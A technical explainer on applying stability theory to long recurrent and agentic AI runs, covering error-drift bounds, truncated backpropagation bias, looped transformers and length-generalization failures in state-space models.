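# Can stability theory for recurrent dynamics bound AI behavior over long autonomous episodes?

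## What a recurrent system is and how errors travel through it

Stability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies whether a system returns to its earlier course after a small disturbance, stays close to that course, or moves further and further away. Engineers use it to show that an aircraft levels out after a gust or that a power grid settles after a line fails. The same question arises for AI systems that work for long periods without supervision, because they compute each step from the results of the step before. An error at step 10 can therefore still affect step 10,000.

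A recurrent system repeatedly applies one rule to its previous state and any new input. Developers often train recurrent AI systems on fairly short sequences, and users then run them for much longer. Tests on short sequences do not establish how a system will behave on long ones. If certain facts about a single step are known, stability theory can be used to reason about a run of any length.

### State, input and transition map

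The *state* of a system, written $h$, is everything it carries from one step to the next. "Everything" is strict here: the system's future may depend on its past only through the state. The *transition map* $\phi$ is the function that takes the current state and the current input $x$ to the next state. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, write a recurrent model as

$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

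and a second function reads the output from the state, $y_t = f(h_t)$.

In a simple recurrent neural network, the state is a list of numbers. At each step, the network multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, adds the input multiplied by a matrix $U$, and squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1, so that $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a variant with gates that control what it keeps, carries two such lists. Its state is the pair, because both are needed to predict what the network does next.

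State-space models are a newer family of recurrent models with a linear update, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$. *Maximally-Informative Retrieval for State Space Model Generation* (2025) notes that once such a model has read a document, the document affects its answer to a given question only through the hidden state. Large language models now use related designs. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), most layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3 carry a recurrent state of fixed size. The model's advertised context limit is one million tokens (words or pieces of words).

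The transformer, the design behind most language models, has no such hidden list, but it becomes recurrent when it generates text. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, its *context*. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, takes the whole context as the state. The random draw can count as the input $x_t$, which keeps $\phi$ an ordinary function. Farid points out that the context grows with every token, so the system never returns to an earlier state. *Chaos in reason* (2026) avoids this growth by using a fixed-length window that drops its oldest token when a new one is added. This suits a model at its context limit better than one that still has room.

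An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running programs or editing files. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as switching between two modes. The model generates text until it emits a tool call, then pauses while the tool runs, and the resulting observation enters the context. The state now includes the contents of any files or databases the agent has changed, as well as the context, because those contents affect what it reads later. *TAPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses "state" more narrowly for what the agent observes at each step. Writing an agent in the form $h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ is easy, but doing so does not show that it meets the assumptions of the stability theorems.

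The agent is also a *closed loop*, meaning a system whose outputs change its later inputs. A recurrent network that transcribes a recording is not a closed loop, because its output doesn't change the recording. Closing the loop can change whether a system is stable. For example, suppose a system's state is one number, updated by $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.5x_t$, where $x_t$ is the input. If two runs receive the same inputs, the gap between their states shrinks by a tenth at every step. If the environment instead returns 0.4 times the previous state as input, the update becomes $h_t = 1.1h_{t-1}$, and the gap grows by a tenth at every step. (If the environment returns −0.4 times the state, the factor is 0.7 and the gap shrinks faster. Control engineers design this kind of feedback deliberately.) A stability result for a model reading fixed text therefore does not guarantee stability when the same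 model acts on an environment.

### Training horizon and run length

The *training horizon* is the number of steps a system sees in training, and the *run length* $T$ is the number of steps it runs in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on two language models, describes a training horizon that increases from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000, then 64,000, and finally one million.

That figure should be interpreted carefully because this phase of training uses text from a fixed collection. At each position, the model receives the true preceding text as input, never its own samples. The loop is therefore open, and the horizon of this phase is zero when measured in steps where the model's output becomes its next input.

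Reinforcement learning does close the loop, because the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. But the training episodes are much shorter than autonomous runs can be. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), on reinforcement learning for long documents, limits the input to 64,000 tokens and the output to 16,000. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes dozens of agents running the company's AI, Claude, that worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof and produced about six billion tokens. Even divided among a hundred agents, that would be 60 million each. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded on a platform that kept a shared graph of theorem statements. In recurrent-system terms, this moved part of the state from the agents' contexts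 to an external record.

Memory is one reason training covers only short runs. Backpropagation through time, the standard method for training recurrent networks, treats a run of $T$ steps as a network $T$ layers deep (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012, *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*). It normally stores the intermediate states of the whole run to work backward through them. Truncated backpropagation saves memory by working backward through only a fixed number of steps, but this biases the gradient.

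The computation required is the other obvious limit. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that this kind of training needs fresh attempts from the current model, each with many tool calls, and its memory measurements go up to 8,192 tokens. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, 50 to 100 training steps took between 14 and 50 hours on 16 or 32 high-end graphics processors. Feedback is also slow because agent tasks typically give a success signal only at the end, so an 11-day task would give one signal every 11 days. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports that earlier work often trained agents to manage memory in environments with fairly short tasks, and that those agents still struggled to use memory in long ones.

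### The error recursion

Suppose a reference system follows the map $\phi$ and the actual system follows a slightly different map $\hat\phi$, and both receive the same inputs. Call their states $h^*_t$ and $h_t$. The *drift* is the distance between them, $e_t = \|h_t - h^*_t\|$. To bound the drift, we need two assumptions about a single step.

- The *per-step error*, the error newly added at one step, is at most $\varepsilon$: $\|\hat\phi(h,x) - \phi(h,x)\| \le \varepsilon$.
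- The *per-step factor* $\lambda$ limits how far one step can spread two states under the same input: $\|\phi(h,x) - \phi(h',x)\| \le \lambda\|h - h'\|$.

The smallest $\lambda$ that works for all pairs of states and all inputs is the *Lipschitz constant* of $\phi$ with respect to the state. For the simple recurrent network, the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so $\lambda$ is at most the norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. A system with $\lambda$ below 1 is *contracting*.

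To get from one step to the next, compare both systems with a third point: where the reference map would send the actual state. The triangle inequality gives

$$e_{t+1} \le \|\hat\phi(h_t,x) - \phi(h_t,x)\| + \|\phi(h_t,x) - \phi(h^*_t,x)\| \le \varepsilon + \lambda e_t.$$

If the two runs start in the same state, the bound is $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon + \lambda\varepsilon$ after two, and so on. The geometric series adds up to

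$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda},$$

or simply $T\varepsilon$ when $\lambda = 1$. Miller and Hardt use this argument to compare two networks with slightly different weights, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference in weights times a constant. In control engineering, Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, likewise treat a learned component's error as an outside disturbance, and the lasting bound they obtain is proportional to that error.

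With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on drift takes these values:

| Per-step factor λ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 26 | 3 × 10²⁰ |

After 10 steps the three systems have similar errors, so a short test would hardly distinguish them. By 100 steps the contracting system's error has levelled off at $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda) = 0.1$, and it stays there no matter how long the run is.

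Better accuracy helps far less when $\lambda$ is above 1. If a user can tolerate a drift of at most 1, the bound passes that limit at step 37 with $\lambda = 1.05$. Cutting $\varepsilon$ tenfold, to 0.001, delays this only to step 81. With $\lambda = 1$, the same cut extends the safe run from 100 steps to 1,000.

These numbers are upper bounds, so the actual error can be much smaller. In a tanh network with 100 units, no two states can be more than 20 apart, so a bound of 26 gives no information. The recursion also assumes the worst case, in which every new error pushes in the worst direction. With $\lambda = 1$, independent errors of random sign would typically add up to about 0.3 after 1,000 steps, while the bound is 10.

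### Why one matrix product governs both errors and gradients

The factor $\lambda$ covers the worst case over all states. Growth along one particular run depends on the *Jacobian* $J_t = \partial h_t/\partial h_{t-1}$, the matrix that records how each number in the new state responds to a small change in each number of the old one. *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) gives the short derivation by Taylor expansion: a small error $\delta$ becomes $J\delta$ after one step, plus terms of order $\delta^2$. Over $T$ steps the matrices multiply,

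$$\delta_T \approx J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1\,\delta_0.$$

This product cannot stretch an error by more than $\lambda^T$, and it may stretch it by much less. If one step doubles errors in one direction and quarters them in another, and the next step does the reverse, each has a per-step factor of 2, but the pair halves every error. Miller and Hardt found something similar in trained LSTM language models that failed their stability condition. They fed the models inputs from the data and searched for the pairs of hidden states that separated most. Even those pairs moved closer together over blocks of about 80 steps for a character-level model and about 100 for a word-level one. The search could have missed a worse pair, so this measurement does not prove that every pair moves closer together.

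The same product appears in training. To adjust the weights, training works backward through the steps to calculate the gradient of the loss, which measures how wrong the output was. An early state $h_k$ affects the loss at a later step $t$ only through the states in between, and the chain rule multiplies their Jacobians: $\partial h_t/\partial h_k = J_t \cdots J_{k+1}$. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) notes that the backward calculation uses the transpose of the forward product. A matrix and its transpose have the same maximum stretch, so errors and gradients grow or shrink together.

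In the one-number system $h_t = wh_{t-1}$, which Pascanu and colleagues also discuss, 100 steps multiply an initial error by $w^{100}$. If $h_0 = 1$, the derivative of $h_{100}$ with respect to $w$ is $100w^{99}$. For $w = 1.05$, the error grows by a factor of about 131 and the derivative is about 12,500. For $w = 0.9$, the error shrinks to about 0.00003 of its initial size and the derivative is about 0.003.

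A recurrent system that amplifies errors is hard to train over long spans. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients diverge in common recurrent networks when their states settle into chaos, meaning motion that never becomes periodic and in which nearby runs separate exponentially. In stable systems, gradients from distant steps shrink toward zero instead, so training gets almost no information about how an early event affected a late result.

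### What a guarantee over a long run would need

A bound on $\varepsilon$ has to hold in the states the system reaches. Held-out accuracy is an average over states much like those in training, but the recursion uses the error at $h_t$, perhaps 10,000 steps into a run. If the system drifts into unfamiliar states, $\varepsilon$ may rise, and the higher error adds to the drift.

The derivation can instead apply the learned map $\hat\phi$ to both states. Then $\varepsilon$ only has to hold along the reference run, but $\lambda$ must limit how the *learned* map behaves between the reference state and the state the system has drifted to. This moves the assumption about unfamiliar states from $\varepsilon$ to $\lambda$. The reference run's own states are also unfamiliar once it passes the training horizon.

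The bound on $\lambda$ has to hold for every state and input that can occur, and for a run of unlimited length it has to be below 1. A value just below 1 may still be too large in practice, because $\lambda = 0.999$ allows a drift of up to 1,000 times the per-step error. A much smaller $\lambda$ shortens the system's memory, because a contracting system loses the traces of old inputs as fast as it loses old errors.

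Even with both bounds, the result limits only the distance between runs. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe contraction as the convergence of all runs to a single run, wherever they start. That single run may be a bad one. For example, a program that prints the same wrong answer for every input has $\lambda = 0$. Language models sometimes fall into repeating one phrase, and Farid analyzes such loops as traps that the model leaves only when random sampling picks a different token. While the loop lasts, small disturbances die out and the text stays close to the reference run, which repeats the same phrase.

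## How truncated backpropagation biases training

*Truncated backpropagation through time* (truncated BPTT) works backward through only $K$ steps, the truncation length, so it ignores effects that take more than $K$ steps to appear. Training can therefore favor weights that work well over short spans but badly over long ones.

### The term that truncation drops

Let $\theta$ stand for the system's weights, so that $h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t, \theta)$. Each step has its own loss $\ell_t$, and the total loss $L$ is their sum. Working backward from step $T$, full backpropagation computes $b_t = \partial L/\partial h_t$, the effect of a small change in the state $h_t$ on the total loss:

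$$b_T = \frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial h_T}, \qquad b_t = b_{t+1}J_{t+1} + \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t}.$$

The last term is the direct effect of $h_t$ on the loss at step $t$. A change in $h_t$ also changes $h_{t+1}$, and the term $b_{t+1}J_{t+1}$ covers all the later losses that it affects in this way. Every step uses the same weights, so the gradient adds up a contribution from each step:

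$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t\,\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta}(h_{t-1},x_t,\theta).$$

*Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) expresses truncation by setting the term $b_{t+1}J_{t+1}$ in this recursion to zero at every $K$th step. This divides the run into windows of $K$ steps, and no gradient passes from one window to the one before it. Training has to store only $K$ states at a time and can update the weights after every window.

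The resulting gradient is *biased*, meaning its average over many data samples still differs from the true gradient, so more data does not remove the error. The same bias arises outside neural networks. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) describes it as the tradeoff for saving memory in hybrid models, which combine a simulator with a learned component.

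With a truncation length of $K$, it is also true that only the loss at the last step of a window is backpropagated through all $K$ steps. Earlier losses go back through fewer, and the first goes back through only one. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, point out that this gives short delays too much weight. In their experiments they moved forward $K$ steps at a time and sent gradients back through $2K$, so every loss was backpropagated through at least $K$ steps.

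### Cutting the gradient and resetting the state

Truncation changes only the backward pass. In the usual version, the final state of one window becomes the starting state of the next. Tallec and Ollivier note that this carried state may still contain usable information about the distant past. But the gradient stops at the start of each window, so it leaves out how the weights affected what the network stored in earlier windows.

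The state carried from one truncation window to the next is slightly out of date, because earlier versions of the weights produced it. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein call this hysteresis and note that small weight updates reduce it (*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, 2021).

Some training procedures also reset the state at the start of each window. This limits the forward horizon to $K$ steps as well, so the system never visits the states it would reach in a long run. Carrying the state over between windows is one remedy for models that fail past their training length. *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property* (2026) analyzes the gradient error when each window starts independently. Its method computes the gradient for an inner stretch of steps, with extra steps on both sides. The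 steps before the stretch reduce the effect of the arbitrary starting state, and the steps after it let later losses contribute to the gradient.

### A one-number example

Consider a system with one number as its state, $h_{t+1} = ah_t + \theta$, with $a = 0.99$. Each step adds $\theta$ to the state, and each addition then fades by 1% per step. In a long run, the effect of $\theta$ on the final state is

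$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial \theta} = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots \approx \frac{1}{1-a} = 100.$$

Truncation keeps only the first $K$ terms, which add up to $(1-a^K)/(1-a)$. The truncated gradient is therefore $1-a^K$ times the true gradient. For $a = 0.99$, that is about 10% of the true gradient at $K = 10$ and 63% at $K = 100$. Keeping 99% would take 459 steps.

Resetting the state to zero causes a matching error in the forward pass. The long-run state is $100\theta$, but 10 steps after a reset it is only about $9.6\theta$.

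In this example the truncated gradient has the right sign but is too small, so a higher *learning rate* (which scales each weight update) would compensate. When one weight has effects with different delays, truncation can also flip the gradient's sign, which a higher learning rate can't fix. Suppose $\theta$ also drives a faster unit, $u_{t+1} = 0.5u_t + \theta$, and the output is $y = 10u - h$. The true long-run effect of $\theta$ on $y$ is $20 - 100 = -80$, but with $K = 10$ the estimate is about $20 - 9.6 = +10.4$. Training to raise $y$ would therefore increase $\theta$, which lowers $y$ in the long run. The estimate has the wrong sign for every $K$ up to 22.

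### Influence balancing

Tallec and Ollivier built a task around this kind of conflict, called *influence balancing*. It has a row of 23 agents, each with one number as its state. At every step, an agent's new state is half its own state plus half the state of its neighbor on the right. The 10 agents on the left also add $\theta$, and the 13 on the right subtract it. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the leftmost agent's state to 1. Tallec and Ollivier compare this to choosing a daily dose of a drug whose effect changes after various delays.

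If $\theta$ stays fixed, each agent settles at its right neighbor's state plus or minus $2\theta$. The leftmost agent therefore settles at $2(10-13)\theta = -6\theta$, and the correct answer is $\theta = -1/6$. A signal from the nearest negative agent takes 10 steps to reach the leftmost agent. With $K = 10$, the gradient contains only positive influences, so training proceeds as if a higher $\theta$ raised the leftmost state, when in the long run a higher $\theta$ lowers it.

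Truncated BPTT diverged at $K = 10$ and also at $K = 100$, and it converged at $K = 200$. The failure at 100 looks odd, because the signals need far fewer steps than that to cross the row. The uneven reach within each window explains it. Losses near the end of a 100-step window include nearly the full effect of −6, but losses near the start include only the early, positive part. If the leftmost state barely changes within a window, the task's equations give these averages:

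| Truncation length K | Average estimated effect of θ (true value −6) | Outcome in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.5 | Diverged |
| 100 | +0.6 | Diverged |
| 200 | −2.7 | Converged |

By the same calculation, the estimate has the correct sign only when $K \geq 110$. If every loss were backpropagated through at least 100 steps, as in Aicher and colleagues' scheme, the estimate at $K = 100$ would be close to −6.

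A smaller learning rate cannot prevent the divergence. It shortens each update, but the updates still go in the wrong direction.

### Removing the bias with random truncation

Tallec and Ollivier's own method, *Anticipated Reweighted Truncated Backpropagation* (ARTBP), cuts the gradient at random places. At each step it drops the term $b_{t+1}J_{t+1}$ with probability $c$. When it keeps the term, it multiplies it by $1/(1-c)$. On average the term then counts with weight

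$$c\cdot 0 + (1-c)\cdot\frac{1}{1-c} = 1,$$

exactly as in full backpropagation. The proof repeats this argument backward from the last step to the first. It holds for any cutting probabilities below 1, including ones that change along the sequence. Random lengths without the compensation factor would still be biased, because a gradient would rarely survive over a long delay.

Random cutting increases variance, so individual estimates scatter more widely around the correct average. With $c = 0.02$, the average window is 50 steps long. If 200 steps pass without a cut, the compensation factors multiply to about 57, and one such window can dominate an update. The method limits this by lowering the cutting probability as the time since the last cut increases. The product then grows like a power of the window's length instead of exponentially, and it stays under control if the system's memory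 fades geometrically. Occasional long windows still need more computer memory.

On the influence balancing task, all five ARTBP runs converged with an average window of only 16 steps. Truncated BPTT with $K = 200$ converged faster, though, because the task is deterministic and ARTBP's random truncation adds the only noise.

ARTBP improved results on real text only modestly. Tallec and Ollivier trained LSTMs to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Test error was 1.43 bits per character with fixed windows of 50 steps and 1.40 with ARTBP's random windows, which averaged 50 steps. Both were worse than the 1.26 to 1.38 that other researchers had reported for similar networks. On the training text, ARTBP did slightly worse than fixed windows. The long-range part of the gradient seems to have mattered little for predicting characters in this collection.

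### When the bias is small enough

Aicher and colleagues asked how large $K$ must be for training to work. Let $G_k$ be the average size of the effect that the state $k$ steps earlier has on a loss. Their main assumption is that $G_k$ eventually shrinks geometrically: beyond some delay $\tau$, each further step back multiplies it by at most $\beta$, with $\beta < 1$. If $M$ also limits how strongly the weights affect the state in a single step, the dropped terms form a geometric series. For $K \ge \tau$, the bias is at most

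$$M\,G_\tau\,\frac{\beta^{K-\tau}}{1-\beta}.$$

This assumption is weaker than contraction because it only has to hold on average over the data and at long delays. For example, a network may amplify small differences at most steps but reset its state to zero whenever it receives a certain input. This network isn't contracting, but its gradients can still fade on average if that input arrives often enough. In the paper's trained LSTMs, individual gradients were noisy and sometimes grew with delay, but their average decayed geometrically.

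The effect on training depends on the *relative bias* $\delta$, the size of the bias divided by the size of the true gradient. If $\delta$ stays below 1, gradient descent still approaches a point where the true gradient is zero, under standard assumptions about smoothness and noise. However, the guaranteed upper bound on the squared gradient after a given number of updates is $1/(1-\delta)$ times as large as it would be without bias. At $\delta = 0.5$ the bound doubles. Because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of updates, training then needs four times as many updates to reach the same bound.

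In the one-number example, $\delta = a^K$, which is 0.90 at $K = 10$ and 0.37 at $K = 100$. On influence balancing, the averages in the table give a relative bias of 1.9 at $K = 10$, 1.1 at $K = 100$ and 0.55 at $K = 200$. The two settings that diverged are the two for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

Aicher and colleagues used the bound to choose $K$ during training. Once per pass through the data, their method measures how gradients fade over a long window and picks the shortest $K$ that keeps the estimated $\delta$ below a target. They tested it by training an LSTM to repeat 10 symbols it had seen earlier. With $K$ fixed at 5, the LSTM never learned the task, and with $K$ fixed at 30, it learned slowly. The adaptive method did at least as well as the best fixed $K$ on this task, and it was competitive with the best fixed $K$ on two word-prediction tasks.

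During the copying task, the chosen truncation length $K$ started small and grew as the network learned. An untrained network has little long-range memory, so its distant gradients are tiny and truncation appears to lose almost nothing. A task can therefore have long-range structure even if the measured bias is low early in training.

The method also had trouble with large states, in which a few directions sometimes faded very slowly. This pushed the estimate of $\beta$ to 1 or above and made the recommended $K$ impractically long. According to the paper, many of these directions probably had little effect on the weights' gradient and could be ignored.

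### Short-horizon bias

Even an exact gradient biases training if the objective covers too short a run. Researchers met this problem when they used gradients to tune the training process itself, for instance to choose learning rates or to train a *learned optimizer*, a model that computes another model's weight updates. Here the "state" is the set of weights of the model being trained, and one step is one update. Real training takes many thousands of updates, so researchers usually computed the objective over only a few hundred or fewer.

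Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that tuning learning rates over a short horizon makes them far too small. Lowering the learning rate quickly damps random fluctuations along steep directions of the loss, which reduces the loss immediately. It also nearly stops progress along the shallow directions, but that harm appears only later. On an artificial problem with 1,000 dimensions, a learning rate schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead ended at a loss of 63.86, compared with 4.25 for a schedule tuned for the full 250 steps.

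Wu and colleagues also tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the schedule tuned for 100 steps as with the one tuned for 20,000. They had computed unbiased gradients for each horizon, so the short objective itself caused the gap. The effect required both noise and a mix of steep and shallow directions in the loss. Without noise, looking only one step ahead was optimal.

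Several methods estimate the gradient of a full run without storing it:

- *Real-time recurrent learning* carries forward a table of how each number in the state depends on each weight. This avoids truncation bias, but a network with 1,000 state numbers and a million weights needs a table of a billion entries.
- *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (UORO), also by Tallec and Ollivier, replaces that table with a much smaller random approximation that is correct on average. The randomness makes the gradient noisy.
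- *Persistent evolution strategies*, which Vicol and colleagues introduced, runs many copies of the system with small random changes to the weights. After each short window, it multiplies a copy's loss by the sum of all the changes that copy has received since the run began. Ordinary evolution strategies count only the changes in the current window and so miss delayed effects.

Persistent evolution strategies gives unbiased gradient estimates for a slightly smoothed version of the loss, and it also works when the loss has no usable gradient. Vicol and colleagues applied it to learned optimizers, learning rates and a control task. Like ARTBP and UORO, it avoids bias but adds noise, so it needs enough copies to average the noise out.

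### Truncated gradients in looped language models

Truncation is being used again in *looped transformers*, language models that apply one block of layers to a hidden state several times before predicting a token. The recurrence runs through the depth of the network, and each loop is one step. More loops add computation without adding weights, but full backpropagation has to store intermediate results for every loop.

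Developers usually choose the truncation length by hand. Shalev Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, lists the main recipes. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights, varies the number of loops during training and backpropagates through the last 8. The Parcae models backpropagate through about the last half of their loops. Ouro has only 4 loops and apparently backpropagates through all of them.

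Shalev Merin then measured how much of the gradient truncation discards in trained models, as the size of the dropped part relative to the full gradient. The table gives the median over texts from outside the training data. (The Huginn figures cover only part of the loop's weights.)

| Model | Loops run | Lost when keeping 1 loop | Keeping 2 | Keeping 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 32 | 90% | 80% | 62% |
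| Parcae-140m | 16 | 81% | 66% | 42% |
| SmolLM2-135M, converted to loop | 8 | 30% | 11% | 1.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 92% | 81% | – |

Huginn still lost 36% of its gradient at 32 loops when backpropagation kept only the last 8, as in its training recipe. In the models other than Ouro, the backward signal shrinks by a roughly constant factor per loop, and the share of the gradient lost follows the same kind of curve as $a^K$ in the one-number example. Ouro's signal grows toward earlier loops, by a fitted factor of 1.88 per loop, so truncation removes most of its gradient. Running Parcae-140m for 64 loops instead of 32 changed the share lost by at most 1.3 percentage points when 8 or fewer loops were kept, because the hidden state has nearly settled by loop 32 and the additional loops contribute little.

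The worst-case stretch of a single loop did not help predict any of this. It was about 14 for Huginn and 30 for Parcae-1.3B, yet backward signals shrink in both models. A bound that multiplied this factor over 8 loops would allow enormous growth.

Shalev Merin fine-tuned Parcae-140m for 600 steps, running 32 loops but sending gradients through only the last one. This removed about 80% of the gradient but only 22% of the benefit of training the loop. The converted SmolLM2 lost 1% of the benefit. One likely reason is that Adam, the standard optimizer, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. If truncation shrinks a gradient without changing its direction, Adam largely restores the size of the update. Shalev Merin arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and a test on two new models did not show that the share of gradient lost predicts the lost benefit better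 than the number of loops kept does. The share of gradient lost also fell during fine-tuning on three of four models, so measurements on a finished model overstate how much truncation removes later in fine-tuning.

Pretraining experiments show a clearer drawback. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared full backpropagation with truncation to half the loops. Truncation saved about 30% of the training computation per token. Using the saved computation to train on more text lowered the loss, but each loop became less useful. By their fitted formula, running a block 8 times was equivalent to about 2.6 separate blocks with full backpropagation and 2.2 with truncation. They suggest that the early loops no longer receive an accurate learning signal.

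*Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the number of loops and the number that receive gradients across nearly 600 training runs, and found that whether truncation helps depends on whether the number of loops is fixed. If a model must run 8 loops, the paper's fitted law predicts that it is better to backpropagate through only the last 2 and use the saved computation for a larger model and more text. This reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss by 34%. If developers can also choose the number of loops, fewer loops with full backpropagation work better. With the same amount of computation, 4 loops with full backpropagation reached a lower loss than 8 loops with backpropagation through 2, at all five model sizes. The difference in loss shrank from 0.028 for the smallest model to 0.009 for the largest, which had about 900 million weights, so it may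 matter less at the scale of commercial models.

The most relevant comparison for long runs is between models that run past their training depth. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with exactly 5 loops and then ran them for 64. With full backpropagation, *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 20.6 at 5 loops to 26.1 at 64. With gradients through only the last 2 loops, it started higher, at 22.3, but rose only to 22.7.

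They attribute this to truncation removing credit for work specific to the early loops. The last 2 loops must produce a good prediction from whatever state they receive, which favors states that further loops leave unchanged. The bias thus made the model less accurate at its training depth and more stable beyond it.

Truncation worked only when the model received the input again at every loop. Without that, truncation raised perplexity at 5 loops from about 40 to 1,046. Huang and colleagues also got stability with full backpropagation by varying the number of loops during training. Perplexity was then 21.2 at 5 loops and 20.9 at 64.

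## What happens when models run past their training length

A recurrent system can run past its training length without any change to its design, but its performance may degrade. *Length generalization* is the ability to maintain performance on sequences longer than those seen in training. Many recurrent models and transformers lack it.

### Measuring performance at each position

Researchers usually test language models for length generalization with *perplexity*. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, the same as a guess among 20 equally likely tokens. A single average over a long document can hide a collapse near its end. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, therefore compute perplexity separately at each position $t$:

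$$\mathrm{PPL}(t) = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x_t \mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1})]\big),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and the average runs over many documents.

Their definition uses the lowest perplexity the model reaches within its training length, at position $t^*$. The model length generalizes up to $T$ if perplexity never exceeds that value between $t^*$ and $T$. Wang (2024), in *LongSSM*, gives a reason to expect a good model to meet this condition. If a text's statistics do not depend on position, extra context cannot make the next token harder to predict on average, so an ideal predictor's perplexity never rises as the context grows.

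### Failure after short contexts and long training

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained small versions of Mamba-2, a widely used state-space model, and gated linear attention (GLA), a related recurrent design, on texts of different lengths. When the training texts were too short, perplexity rose once the model passed the training length. Training on longer texts fixed this, and larger models needed longer texts.

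Training for more steps made the problem worse. A Mamba-2 with 85 million weights, trained on 1,024-token texts, at first generalized well to longer texts, but began to fail after about 13 billion training tokens. That is 7.5 times the amount recommended by the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 tokens per weight. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a larger Mamba-2 trained on 512-token texts. As training continued, the model's recall improved within the training length and declined beyond it. Developers who test only on short texts would therefore see steady improvement and miss the decline on longer ones.

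Smaller choices also matter, such as the length of the warm-up, the period at the start of most training runs when the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. Extending the warm-up from 10% to 25% of training made a small Mamba-2 perform worse past its training length.

### How early tokens disturb later predictions

A model that used only its latest 2,048 tokens would work equally well on text of any length. A recurrent model cannot drop older tokens, because they have left traces in its state. If it fails on long texts, those traces must be interfering with how it processes recent tokens.

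To measure this, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare two predictions for the token after position $T$. One uses the full text, and the other uses only the part from position $t$ onward. They call the difference *Effective Remembrance*:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac12\sum_{v}\big|q(v\mid x_{0:T}) - q(v\mid x_{t:T})\big|,$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A value of 0 means that the tokens before $t$ have no effect on the prediction, and 1 means that they change it completely. In ordinary text, removing words from thousands of positions back should change very little.

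The publicly released Mamba-2 models were trained on 2,048-token texts and tested at four times that length. In the version with 1.3 billion weights, removing the earliest tokens drastically changed the prediction, even though those tokens should have mattered least.

### The unexplored states hypothesis

The released models start every training text with a state of all zeros, so training covers only the states that arise within 2,048 steps of that start. Many of the *attainable states*, which are the states a system would reach if it ran on long sequences, may lie outside that range. According to the *unexplored states hypothesis*, recurrent models fail on long sequences because training exposes them to only part of the distribution of attainable states, and long training makes them overfit to that part.

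In this argument, the output is a function of the current input and the current state. In text, the tokens at position 50,000 look much like those at position 500, so the input still resembles the training data. If the output goes wrong, the state must be unlike those reached in training, and the per-step error $\varepsilon$ can be higher in such a state than it was in training.

Measurements of the state fit this account. In a Mamba-2 with 130 million weights, the spread of the state's values nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. A few parts of the state accounted for most of the change.

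A repaired version of the same model worked on long texts even though its state was larger at almost every position, so the growth itself does not seem to explain the failure. Unlike the original's, the repaired model's state distribution barely changed after the training length.

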